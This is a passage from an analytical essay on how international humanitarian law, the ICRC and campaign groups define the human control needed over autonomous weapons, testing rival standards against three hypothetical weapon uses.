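McFarland's test depends on the word "unacceptably" but does not specify who decides what is acceptable. Blanchard and colleagues want a legitimate forum that includes armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations to set the limits through deliberation. They concede that defining such a community for the whole world is difficult. They also warn that different bodies may rate the same weapon differently, and that one body may change its rating over time.

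For now, national authorities and individual officers decide the level of human control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that Australian policy requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for each military function that uses AI, and lets that officer choose how humans will control it. The Pentagon's directive also leaves the level open. As of November 2026, Blycha and colleagues had found no public evidence of whether the department had made the update that the White House ordered in June. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) argues, on grounds of military effectiveness as well as restraint, that Congress should set a statutory minimum for human involvement in decisions to use lethal force.

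Any of these bodies can set a stricter limit than IHL does, but not a looser one. Talk of acceptable risk may mislead here, because Article 57 requires all feasible precautions. An attacker who has brought the risk below some agreed ceiling must still take any further step that would spare civilians with little military disadvantage. Blanchard and colleagues mention a British safety principle that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which is closer to the treaty than a fixed ceiling.

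A related objection, also not taken from the literature, is that the standard may be circular. Users must be able to perform their duties, but many of those duties require only what is feasible, so leaving out a weapon's radio link might seem to remove the minimum requirement. McFarland's wording suggests an answer, because he refers to the obligations that personnel "normally bear" in relation to an operation. On this reading, users must be able to perform the duties they would have had with an ordinary weapon, and the lack of a radio link counts against using the weapon. The same reading would count against many missiles, so it needs his allowance for cases in which the risk is low.

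### Proportionality and risk

The proportionality rule already deals partly with risk. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a family of five is in the house next to a target, and a strike would kill them, the expected loss is half a life. A supervisor can watch for anything that raises this figure, but judging whether the attack is lawful also requires comparing the figure with the military advantage. The same expected loss might be acceptable if the target is a headquarters and excessive if it is an empty lorry. The risk of harming civilians is therefore different from the risk of violating the rule, and an attack that is certain to harm civilians can still be proportionate.

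Blanchard and colleagues try to express such a comparison with a formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy. It multiplies the degree to which a weapon interferes with a legal principle by the abstract weight of that principle, then divides the result by the importance of the competing interest times that interest's own weight. A high result favours protecting the principle. Blanchard and colleagues decline to put in numbers because people could see the values as arbitrary.

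A more serious problem is that the formula would mislead a commander about what to weigh in a single attack. Its examples of a competing interest are national security and strategic deterrence, but the proportionality rule counts only the concrete and direct military advantage of the attack. Its example of a principle is distinction, which can't be weighed against military advantage because no amount of advantage permits an attack directed at civilians. The formula may still help states decide which weapons to regulate.

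Devitt describes proportionality as an assessment that commanders must make for themselves, although international courts then ask what a reasonable commander would have done. Risk monitoring can support that assessment by alerting the commander that people have entered the area or that the target has lost its value. The commander can then weigh the attack again, but the monitoring cannot determine how many lives a given military advantage would justify.

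This limits how far McFarland's standard can guide a commander, but it still gives the commander workable questions to ask. These are what could happen during the operation to make a strike unlawful, how anyone involved would learn of it, and whether they could act before the weapon did. If they are unlikely to learn of it or act in time, the commander can reduce the area, the time or the number of weapons until such a development is very unlikely. Winter's rule of constant supervision is simpler to apply, but it would forbid case B over an empty desert, where a supervisor would have almost nothing to do.

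### Directives issued beforehand

Some writers think people can exercise enough control before a weapon is deployed. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, calls this "meaningful human command" and proposes an "advance control directive", a document that governs a weapon during a stated period in which nobody can intervene. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves.

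To prepare one, a commander works through simulated missions with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. They slow down engagements that would be too fast for people to follow, and speed up long patrols that would bore them. The directive then records:

- what the weapon can do and where it is vulnerable
- the terrain, weather and types of mission for which the commander authorises it
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk
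- who answers for which functions, and what records the weapon must keep

During the mission, the weapon compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive. Devitt argues only that if the use of a weapon is justified, a directive should set out why, and doesn't endorse any particular weapon.

Blycha and colleagues describe how software could enforce such orders. In their fictional example, a search-and-rescue drone carries a chip that checks each manoeuvre against the mission plan and blocks any that breaks it, even when the radio link is down. The drone's authority to continue lapses at limits set in the plan. If the link is down, an order to stop takes effect only once it returns. They leave the application to lethal autonomous weapons for another paper.

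Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that limits of this kind can amount to meaningful control without live supervision. His example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Its user can keep it away from farmland, or release it at night when farmers are indoors and enemy tanks are still out. Wood also maintains that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun, though with gross negligence. This second example is awkward for his side of the legal argument, because it shows that a person can have control in his sense and still breach every duty of care.

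Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* takes the contrary position that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control while the weapon is in use. Devitt's own medical comparison gives this some support. Ample evidence shows that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, largely because illnesses change in ways that patients and doctors did not discuss. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions and that it will not change its mind. This is a fair answer for a torpedo sent to disable one ship, but less so for a weapon used on roads near a town, where conditions, like illnesses, can change in unexpected ways.

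In McFarland's terms, a directive replaces information with predictions and influence with limits fixed in advance, so it is only as good as the predictions. Its most valuable part is probably the rule that authority lapses, which limits how long the predictions have to hold. In *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Conroy (2024), the same scholar writing under a later name, adds that users must be able to vouch for a weapon's behaviour while it is beyond their reach. Conroy concedes that the level of predictability required will probably remain subjective.

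### Verdicts on the three cases

Case A, the ship's gun, meets the standard easily. The operator can watch the radar picture and hold fire, and few changes in ten minutes on the open sea would make a strike unlawful. The main such change is an approaching aircraft, so the operator needs information about air traffic as well as a working switch. If the console failed, the captain would have to weigh the missile threat against the danger of a gun that nobody could stop from the console.

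In case B, the user has no information or influence for two hours. McFarland's view permits this over empty desert, where little can go wrong that an operator would need to correct. Over a district with villages, the radar could stop beside a house without the user knowing or being able to respond. A directive could shorten the search to, say, fifteen minutes after fresh reconnaissance and keep it away from houses. Without such limits, the launch there would be unlawful.

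In Case C, the supervisor has a radio link and a veto, but the attack still falls short on busy roads because the supervisor cannot tell the lorries apart in the time available. The attack could become lawful with far fewer drones, a longer pause before each strike and a camera picture good enough to show who is in the lorry. If no camera could show that, slowing the swarm would not help, and the commander would have to find another way to identify the military lorries or call off the attack.

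## The view that a human must assess every possible strike in advance

McFarland's test lets a commander activate a weapon and deal with some problems as they arise, if people can notice them and act in time. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) puts more weight on the moment of activation. It holds that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must already be satisfied that any strike it could make would be lawful, whatever triggers the strike, anywhere in the search area and at any time until the weapon stops operating. The ICRC took this position in an October 2025 paper, which it reissued that December with a summary and editorial changes.

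The argument starts from the premise that commanders and combatants must determine whether their attacks are lawful. The user of an autonomous weapon has to do this without knowing what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. Once activated, the weapon can strike without further human decision, so the ICRC concludes that the user must make the legal judgement before activation. For the same reason, it treats each attack as starting at activation. Since the user cannot tell which of the possible strikes will happen, the judgement has to cover all of them.

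The assessment must account for "all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes in circumstances" between activation and strike, but not for every possible change. For example, someone who activates a weapon at seven for two hours must allow for shoppers at a market that opens at eight. The ICRC does not specify how likely a change must be to count as reasonably foreseeable, and how strict the standard is depends largely on that threshold.

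### How the assessment leads to limits

A person can assess every possible strike only if there are few kinds of strike to consider. The ICRC therefore considers the assessment possible only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

For example, the user of a weapon that can strike only one class of warship has to determine the legal status of one kind of object. If the weapon can strike anything with an engine, the user also has to think about ambulances, tractors and school buses.

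A larger search area contains more roads, buildings and people, and a longer search gives those people more time to move. The number of strikes matters because each raises its own question of proportionality, and destroying the tenth tank may bring more or less military advantage than destroying the first. The ICRC would let the user weigh several strikes together only if they are related, such as when all are meant to disable one air-defence system.

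Civilians near the target make the assessment hardest, particularly in cities. The user must also count foreseeable indirect harm, however distant or delayed. A strike on a vehicle beside an electricity substation might cut the power to a hospital across town, and the user would have to consider such effects for every place where a target might stop.

The user also has to understand the weapon well enough to predict what it will do. That requires knowing how its sensors perform at night or in bad weather, what its target profile contains and how it responds to decoys. The ICRC considers using a weapon without that knowledge "tantamount to blind firing". It reaches the same conclusion about weapons whose target selection changes through machine learning after activation. It also doubts that a commander could anticipate the effects of complex swarms, because the drones' interactions can produce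 behaviour that nobody programmed.

The ICRC gives no maximum area, duration or number of strikes. *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), poses detailed legal questions about 43 scenarios in land, naval and air operations but leaves states to answer them. A single limit for all attacks would probably be of little use, since a weapon operating for two hours over open ocean can be safer than one operating for ten minutes over a market.

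### Targets whose legal status is stable

Advance assessment works best when a target's legal status is unlikely to change before the strike. A warship is a military objective when its enemy activates a weapon, and will almost certainly remain one for the next two hours. The same is generally true of missiles, military radars, tanks and fighter jets. The ICRC accepts these as targets for autonomous weapons because they are military objectives by nature.

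A requisitioned lorry is a military objective only while soldiers are using it. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries military personnel for a time and returns to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes. The bus has the same shape, heat and speed on both journeys, so a better sensor would not help unless it could detect who was on board and why.

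Other objects become military objectives because of their location, such as a hill, or their purpose, such as a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. To judge purpose, the user must work out what the enemy intends, which is difficult to put into a target profile. The presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt also protects the bus and the lorry, but not the warship.

Military objects are also usually easier to recognise. The ICRC points out that a merchant ship is unlikely to match the sonar signature and other features of a particular type of enemy submarine.

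These are good reasons to prefer targets that are military by nature, but attacking such targets is not always lawful. An army may convert an armoured personnel carrier into an ambulance. An abandoned tank still looks like a tank, though destroying it may no longer bring any military advantage. The user has to consider whether such vehicles could be in the area. Civilians may also be near the target, so a strike on an obviously military radar can still be disproportionate.

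### Weapons aimed at people

A person's legal status can change faster than a vehicle's. A soldier who is a lawful target may become protected within a second, after being wounded or surrendering. There is no single agreed way to surrender. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium are among the states that regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as an offer to negotiate. In sensor data, a soldier putting down a rifle may look much like one preparing to fire it.

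A civilian's legal protection can depend on motive. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base loses protection during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy but keeps it if the aim is to sell them, and the two thefts could look identical from the air.

Keeping civilians out of the area would solve much of the problem with lorries, but some enemy soldiers there might still be wounded or trying to surrender when the weapon detected them. The ICRC adds that using such weapons in large numbers could leave no survivors and so violate the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that nobody will be spared.

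The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violations. This claim about risk is weaker than a claim that existing law forbids every such attack. The ICRC also seeks a ban partly on ethical grounds. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president jointly called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line". The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a December post on its law blog, repeated the call for a ban.

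The proposed ban would still allow an autonomous weapon to destroy a tank and kill its crew, who might also have wanted to surrender. It would apply only when a person, rather than a vehicle, triggers the weapon. This follows the precedent of landmines, as most states have banned mines that a person sets off but not those designed for vehicles. The distinction is workable, but it does not fully answer the concern about surrender.

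### Existing law and the proposed treaty

The ICRC says that its proposals are grounded in existing law and that a rigorous weapons review should already produce many of the same limits. But it also describes the prohibitions and restrictions it wants as "additional and complementary to existing IHL". The table separates what the ICRC thinks the law already requires from what it would like states to add.

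| Subject | Existing law, as the ICRC reads it | What it wants in a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Users may not employ a weapon whose effects they cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain | An express ban on such weapons |
| People | Any person the weapon targets must be a lawful target at the time, which users can rarely ensure | A ban on weapons designed or used to target people |
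| Objects | Any object the weapon targets must be a military objective at the time | Only military objectives by nature |
| Area, duration and number of strikes | Tight enough for the user to assess every possible strike | Express limits on all of them |
| Civilian presence | The ordinary rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions | Use only where civilians and civilian objects are absent |
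| Supervision | All feasible precautions, including a choice of weapon that permits intervention where the rules require it | Supervision and timely intervention as far as feasible, and otherwise a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism |

The difference would matter to a commander who wanted to attack lorries inside a fenced military depot. If reliable information showed that no civilian lorry could enter during the attack, every lorry there might be a lawful target. The attack could then comply with existing law, but the proposed treaty would prohibit it because lorries of that type are not military by nature.

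A fixed rule would therefore prohibit some otherwise lawful attacks, but it would be easier to follow and would not depend on a commander's confidence that the depot was closed. Armed forces could still attack the lorries with weapons that a person aims.

States have not agreed to the rule. The expert group's draft included it in December 2025 but no longer did by July 2026, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. Elsewhere, the ICRC says that it does not seek to ban all autonomous weapons and that existing law "does not provide all the answers".

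### Combining different kinds of control

The ICRC had earlier worked on practical limits with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) drew on a workshop that tested fictional uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air. They concluded that users need "reasonable certainty" about a weapon's effects, and that no single set of controls would provide it everywhere.

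They divide the available controls into three groups:

- **The weapon:** restrict its targets, range, operating time and explosive effects, and make it shut down if it malfunctions or leaves its area.
- **The environment:** use it where there are no civilians, or keep them out with barriers, warnings and exclusion zones.
- **Human–machine interaction:** let people supervise the weapon and override or deactivate it.

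Strength in one group can make up for weakness in another. The crew of a ship under attack by many missiles may have no time for careful decisions, so they have to rely more on a narrow target profile and a clear area. If an enemy is likely to jam the radio link, the user should plan for the loss of supervision by limiting what the weapon can do alone.

Live supervision may be unnecessary in a few cases where the other controls give enough certainty about the effects of attacking objects. Boulanin and colleagues contrast a military ship, whose status should remain stable, with a bridge, which would require real-time control over the surroundings because its status may change. They doubt that limits on the weapon and the environment would ever be enough for weapons aimed at people. They expect such weapons to need live human involvement in all circumstances, whereas the ICRC proposes banning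 them.

This framework makes the ICRC's standard more practical by giving a commander several ways to reduce the number of possible unlawful strikes, but the commander must still decide when the combination is good enough. In a later SIPRI report, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) found that IHL has no general rule on the type and degree of human–machine interaction it requires. They argued that users must be able to foresee a weapon's effects, keep its operation within the law and trace what it did back to the people involved.

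They also found that states and experts disagree about whether the law regulates only the effects of military action or also requires human judgement. Advance assessment is relevant under either reading, because an army concerned only with effects still has to predict them.

### Measuring exposure in case B

The anti-radar munition in case B searches 400 square kilometres for two hours. Suppose that something other than an enemy military radar, such as a civilian radar with a similar signal, triggers it at a constant rate of 0.0005 times per square kilometre per hour. This invented rate means one false trigger, on average, for every 2,000 square kilometres searched for an hour.

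The expected number of false triggers is the rate multiplied by the area and the time, or 0.0005 × 400 × 2 = 0.4. If false triggers occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33 per cent. The table shows how this changes with a smaller area or a shorter search.

| Search | Expected false triggers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 400 square kilometres for two hours | 0.4 | 33% |
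| 400 square kilometres for half an hour | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 50 square kilometres for two hours | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 50 square kilometres for half an hour | 0.0125 | 1.2% |

The munition has only one warhead, so it might hit a real radar before a false trigger occurs. The percentages are therefore upper limits on the chance of a wrong strike.

A smaller search also gives the munition less opportunity to find its intended target. If real radars trigger it five times as often as other objects do, one strike in six will hit the wrong object. Halving the search area at random makes both correct and mistaken strikes less likely, but doesn't change the proportion that are mistaken. To reduce that proportion, the user needs a more precise target profile, or reconnaissance showing which areas contain enemy radars and no similar civilian signals.

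The constant rate is also a simplification. Information ages during the search, so the second hour may well be more dangerous than the first.

This calculation measures the risk of false triggers, not whether the launch is lawful. A false trigger could kill many people at a busy airport but might injure nobody at an unmanned transmitter in the desert. The calculation also leaves out the danger to people in a house when the munition correctly identifies a military radar parked beside it. Even a 1.2 per cent chance of error may be unacceptable if the commander could easily avoid it.

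### Does the standard demand more than the law asks of other weapons?

Taken literally, a duty to ensure that every possible strike is lawful would be impossible to meet, because any weapon can malfunction and a shell can land where its crew had no reason to expect. Legality generally depends on what attackers could reasonably expect and what precautions were feasible. Boulanin and colleagues describe a school of thought, which they say includes Schmitt and Thurnher, that would apply no stricter test to autonomous weapons. On this view, a user who has properly chosen the weapon need only take all feasible precautions against incidental harm.

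The ICRC's qualifications bring its view closer to this ordinary standard. It includes only reasonably foreseeable changes in circumstances, and elsewhere asks users to predict effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty". The user also does not have to list every strike separately. It may be enough to establish that everything in the area that matches the profile is a lawful target and that no strike at a likely location would be disproportionate.

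The standard still differs in how it treats rare but serious harm. Suppose a mobile radar is equally likely to stop at any of 100 places. One is beside a clinic, where a strike would kill 30 people, and the other 99 are empty. The expected loss is 0.3 of a life, which destroying an important radar might justify, but the strike beside the clinic could still be plainly excessive.

Under the 2019 American working paper, the commander weighs the risk to civilians from activating the weapon against the expected advantage. That could permit the launch if there was no feasible way to avoid the clinic. Under the ICRC's standard, the low average does not justify the launch, because a foreseeable strike at one of the places would be unlawful. The commander has to exclude the clinic from the search area or choose another weapon.

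The proportionality rule applies to each "attack", so which approach matches the treatment of other weapons depends on whether the attack is the launch or each strike. The ICRC is applying the usual test if each strike is an attack, but asking for more than that test requires if the launch is the attack. The problem seldom arises with a gun aimed at a known radar, because its crew can find out whether a clinic is nearby.

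Known error rates cause another difficulty. If testing shows that software mistakes 2 per cent of civilian lorries for military ones, an error on a busy road is reasonably foreseeable. The ICRC would classify activating a weapon against military vehicles as an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. That is convincing on a road with 500 civilian lorries, but the conclusion is less clear if only one might pass, giving a 2 per cent chance of a wrong match. The ICRC does not say whether that risk is small enough, and a soldier identifying lorries by eye would also make some mistakes.

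Earlier treaties offer models for the limits the ICRC wants. A 1907 convention required certain naval mines to become harmless when their users lost control of them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some weapons from its ban if, among other conditions, they contain fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to detect and engage a single target object. States had to negotiate these limits, so the precedents support the case for a new treaty better than the claim that general law already contains such limits.

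The view that a human must assess strikes in advance therefore accurately describes existing duties if it is limited to foreseeable strikes and allows the small risks of error that the law allows elsewhere. The requirement that each foreseeable strike be proportionate is more open to dispute. A rule that allowed attacks only on targets that are military by nature, or only in places without civilians, would be new law.

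### Cases A, B and C under this standard

Case A, the ship's gun, passes because incoming missiles are military by nature, the gun is active for only ten minutes, and the operator can hold fire. Before switching to automatic mode, the captain must be satisfied that no civilian aircraft is likely to come within range and match the target profile. If a scheduled flight is due to cross the area, the crew may need to narrow the profile or the gun's field of fire.

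In case B, the launch can be lawful over desert that recent reconnaissance has shown to be empty, provided that the user can rule out civilian sources of similar signals. Since nobody can intervene, the ICRC would expect the munition to destroy or neutralise itself if it found no target. Over a district with villages, the commander must be satisfied that a strike would be proportionate wherever the radar could foreseeably stop. The commander is unlikely to be able to conclude this for an area of 400 square kilometres over two hours. Using a smaller area that excluded every occupied building might satisfy existing law, but the proposed treaty would also require that the area contain no civilians or civilian objects.

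Case C fails more clearly than under either of the previous views. The lorries are military only by use, civilian lorries can match the same profile, and traffic near the town can change throughout the forty minutes. Sending fewer drones would give the supervisor more time, but the lorries' status could still change. Closing the roads to civilian lorries might make the attack lawful under current law, if the commander could also rule out excessive harm to people nearby. The ICRC's proposed treaty would still forbid it, unless the drones waited for a person to approve each target and so ceased to be autonomous weapons.

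## The view that a human must control each attack

One view holds that a person must control each attack, using information that is still current when the attack happens. Its supporters call this "meaningful human control", a phrase that has spread widely since 2013, though its users disagree about how much control it requires. The view is stricter than the ICRC's approach, in which the assessment takes place before activation and can cover every strike a weapon might make over the next two hours.

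### Article 36 and the two premises

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the Protocol's rule on reviewing new weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in an April 2013 paper on British policy. The group wanted international law to require such control "over individual attacks". Without that qualification, a government could claim to control a weapon because it had tested the weapon and trained the crew.

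The Oxford researcher Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing partner, worked out the idea in a 2016 briefing for diplomats, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that someone who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not really control the weapon. Under the second premise, a weapon that waits for human approval before every strike can still lack meaningful human control.

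Roff and Moyes list four elements of control:

- The technology is predictable and reliable, and its user can find out what it is doing and why.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the place where it will operate.
- A person starts the weapon while that information is still relevant, and timely intervention remains possible.
- Identifiable people answer for the result, and know beforehand that they will.

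In the third element, "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and another system or process may intervene instead of a person. A mechanism that destroys a munition when it leaves its search area might therefore count. Roff and Moyes also want control before a war, through design and training, and afterwards, through accountability. This resembles McFarland's wider control, but they do not accept it as a replacement for control during an attack.

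### Why control must attach to each attack

Roff and Moyes place the duty at the tactical level, the lowest level at which someone has to apply the law. A general who orders the destruction of all enemy armour in a province does not control the attacks that follow. A weapon may move from one attack to another only if a person orders it to, after judging whether the next attack would be lawful.

Supporters of this view infer it from Article 57, which applies to those who plan or decide upon an attack. They think the drafters expected people to use their judgement in each attack. The article assumes human judgement about attacks but does not specify a rank or level of command, so it only weakly supports restricting control to the tactical level.

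Roff and Moyes also argue that new technology can stretch the law's own terms, including "attack". If lawyers came to treat a two-hour search of a whole province by dozens of weapons as one attack, a single judgement at the start would satisfy the law, although the commander would know very little about the places where the weapons might strike. Roff and Moyes conclude that telling armed forces to comply with the law is not enough, and they want a requirement of human control to prevent such stretching.

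Roff and Moyes's standard also depends on what "attack" means. They accept that one attack can include several strikes on several targets, and that nobody has settled how far apart in space or time those strikes may be. Six strikes on one tank column within a minute would presumably be a single attack, and six strikes on radars scattered over 400 square kilometres probably would not, but they offer no test for the cases in between.

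### Five levels of control

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of academics that campaigns for limits on military robots, tried to be more definite. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, its chair, Noel Sharkey (2018), adapted five levels of control from research on how people supervise machines.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
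|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal |
| 2 | Software lists possible targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the strike | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software selects targets and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

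At the first three levels, the weapon does not attack until a person acts, so it falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. Sharkey's scheme rules out all autonomous weapons and also the non-autonomous weapons at level 3. He rejects level 3 because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. Level 2 at least makes the person compare targets, though Sharkey worries that people short of time would pick the top entry in a ranked list.

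### The objection to a short veto

Sharkey argues against level 4 by distinguishing two kinds of reasoning. People ride bicycles and play tennis using fast, automatic reasoning. They make diplomatic decisions using slow, deliberate reasoning, which needs attention and memory and breaks down under stress or time pressure. A supervisor with only a few seconds to veto a strike has to rely on the automatic kind.

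Automatic reasoning is badly suited to identifying targets. People who rely on it settle ambiguous evidence at once, invent intentions to explain what they see, favour what they already believe and ignore missing evidence. Sharkey imagines a hurried observer who mistakes people loading muckrakes onto a truck for fighters loading rifles. In another of his examples, a man firing a rifle looks like an enemy until someone looks around and sees a wolf hunting the man's goats. He also cites the Patriot missile crews who shot down friendly aircraft during the Iraq war.

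He also raises a legal objection. IHL requires attackers to presume civilian status when in doubt, but if a supervisor has only a veto, the strike goes ahead unless they intervene. If the supervisor can't tell whether a lorry is military and hesitates, the lorry is attacked despite the doubt. An order to veto every doubtful strike would help only if the supervisor had time to notice the doubt. The objection is strong for lorries but weak for incoming missiles, because the presumption protects people and objects normally used for civilian purposes.

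Both objections concern a veto that the supervisor has only a short time to use. A supervisor with ten minutes and a clear picture could deliberate about the target and stop the strike in time. Sharkey's five levels do not include this case, which is a gap in the scheme because a slow weapon used against a slow target could allow it.

### What a commander must be able to do

Sharkey ends with five conditions for meaningful control. In Sharkey's view, whoever commands or operates the weapon should:

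1. know fully what is happening in and around the target area when starting a particular attack
2. be able to notice and react to changes since the planning stage, such as a target losing its military status
3. take an active mental part in the attack
4. have enough time to consider the nature of the target, the need for the attack and the harm it may cause
5. have a means of suspending or aborting the attack rapidly

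The list describes sensible practice, but it is stricter than present law. An artillery crew that fires at coordinates supplied by a scout does not have full awareness of the target area, and nobody can recall the shell. IHL permits such attacks when the attackers have taken all feasible precautions. The conditions would prohibit much ordinary warfare if they applied to every weapon. Applying them only to autonomous weapons would require a reason to treat those weapons differently, and the general rules on attacks contain no such distinction.

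### A strict default with agreed exceptions

A year later, ICRAC published a more flexible model in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), by the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini. They think earlier proposals were wrong to look for one formula to fit every weapon and every use.

They considered the Dutch government's proposal too permissive because it located control in the planning of an operation. That can work when planners already know where the target is, but it works poorly for a weapon that searches for targets while it operates, because the state still owes civilians a duty of care after its people can no longer influence what happens. A uniform strict rule would be too restrictive, since it would prohibit defensive guns whose lawfulness hardly anyone disputes.

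Amoroso and Tamburrini give the human who controls an attack three roles. First, the person acts as a fail-safe, stopping a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or causing excessive harm. Second, the person makes accountability possible. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and if programmers, commanders and operators each had only a small part in an unforeseen strike, a court might be unable to convict any of them. Third, the person acts as a moral agent, so that a human makes the decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property.

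The third role comes from the principle of human dignity, which applies to enemy soldiers as well as civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that people attacked by a machine have no chance to appeal to the humanity they share with the other side. But soldiers under artillery fire have no such chance either. A defender of the argument could answer that a person at least decided to shell that position, but someone who releases an autonomous weapon into a small area has also, to some extent, decided to attack that area.

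Their model makes levels 1 and 2 the default for all weapons. States may then agree on exceptions, written as "if–then" rules. The "if" part describes the mission, the surroundings and the weapon's abilities, and the "then" part gives the level of control. For example, if a weapon only intercepts incoming rockets, then a supervisor with a veto is enough. The table lists the main exceptions they would consider.

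| Use | Least human control allowed | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Anything without an agreed exception | Level 2 | Chooses among the targets that the software suggests |
| A target that planners have already identified and located | Level 3 | Confirms that nothing relevant has changed |
| People, or objects with people inside, where there are no civilians | Level 3 | Checks for anyone wounded or surrendering |
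| Purely defensive fire at incoming shells and rockets | Level 4 | Watches and can override the weapon |

Abilities such as loitering, swarming and using machine learning to make decisions count against an exception because they make a weapon harder to predict. Level 5 is ruled out unless the limits on area and time are so tight that every targeting decision can be reliably traced to a person.

Two kinds of guided missile show where Amoroso and Tamburrini draw that line. If an operator identifies a line of enemy tanks and fires a salvo of missiles that divide the tanks among themselves, the attack counts as level 1, because the operator chose those tanks. The British Brimstone missile can instead search for targets inside a box that its user has drawn on the map. The user must have good reason to think the box contains targets, since the missile cannot loiter and would otherwise be wasted.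 Amoroso and Tamburrini still conclude that the missile selects the target, and they would not exempt it.

They support this with the missile's history. An early version could only search for targets by itself, which conflicted with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a laser-guided mode in which a person picks the target. The episode shows that a major military power was reluctant to rely on the autonomous mode in that war, but not that the mode was unlawful, because rules of engagement are often stricter than the law.

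Amoroso and Tamburrini also changed Sharkey's level 4. His version gives the supervisor "restricted time to veto", while theirs refers only to a supervisor who can override the weapon, so it also covers a veto with ample time. They would still allow such a veto only for defensive weapons, but the argument against a short veto does not explain why a long one should be unacceptable in an attack on, for example, a warship.

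### What the campaigners asked for in 2026

The main campaign groups want a treaty. In January 2026 Human Rights Watch asked the UN expert group to add explicit bans on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control and on autonomous weapons that target people. It was willing to accept the expert group's phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", because it cared more about the substance than the term.

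Human Rights Watch (2025) takes a stricter position on timing than the ICRC. It told the expert group that absolute control is unnecessary, but that a person should exercise control at the time of the attack and "not long before". The usefulness of a kill switch depends on how long the operator has to use it, and limits set in advance become less useful as time passes.

Human Rights Watch also distrusts the argument that autonomous weapons would be safe in deserts. Supporters of cluster munitions made the same argument about attacking tanks there, but states that acquired the munitions repeatedly used them in towns. This is a good reason to worry about letting states acquire a weapon, though it has less bearing on whether a particular launch over an empty desert is lawful.

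Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch helped to found, argued in its March *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. By August, the coalition was warning in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that the talks' growing focus on compliance with international law could downplay the wider importance of human control. It also wanted the negotiations to take up a ban on anti-personnel systems, which the expert group's text did not include.

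On 12 November, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that inaction at that month's review conference would leave civilians dangerously exposed. The conference did not give negotiators a mandate for a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed this to American and Russian opposition.

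### Present law and a future treaty

Supporters of meaningful human control sometimes claim that IHL already requires it, and sometimes that a new treaty should. Roff and Moyes make the first claim, describing case-by-case human judgement as implied by existing law. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic combined the two in *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*, which called for a treaty to "clarify and strengthen" IHL. Such a treaty would both restate duties that armed forces already have and add new ones.

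The expert group's final report gave the first claim some support. Human Rights Watch, in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), welcomed the report for affirming that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But according to a United Nations transcript of the session, Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, said it understood the references to control and judgement to create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and not to require constant direct control of a weapon.

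Existing law supports part of this view. The duty to take feasible precautions will often require a person to watch and intervene where that is practicable. When a drone has a camera, a radio link and several minutes before it strikes, the duty can require something close to ICRAC's conditions.

No general rule, however, requires full awareness or a means of aborting every attack. No rule makes level 2 the default either, and Amoroso and Tamburrini's exceptions would mean nothing until states agreed on them. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch complained that the draft's prohibitions largely repeated existing IHL and asked for more specific rules, including a ban on weapons without meaningful control. Its request also suggests that existing IHL contains no such ban.

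One can argue for a treaty without showing that the law already contains these rules. States can decide that autonomous weapons would spread too easily or make responsibility too hard to trace, and so prohibit uses that are now lawful.

### Is the phrase too vague?

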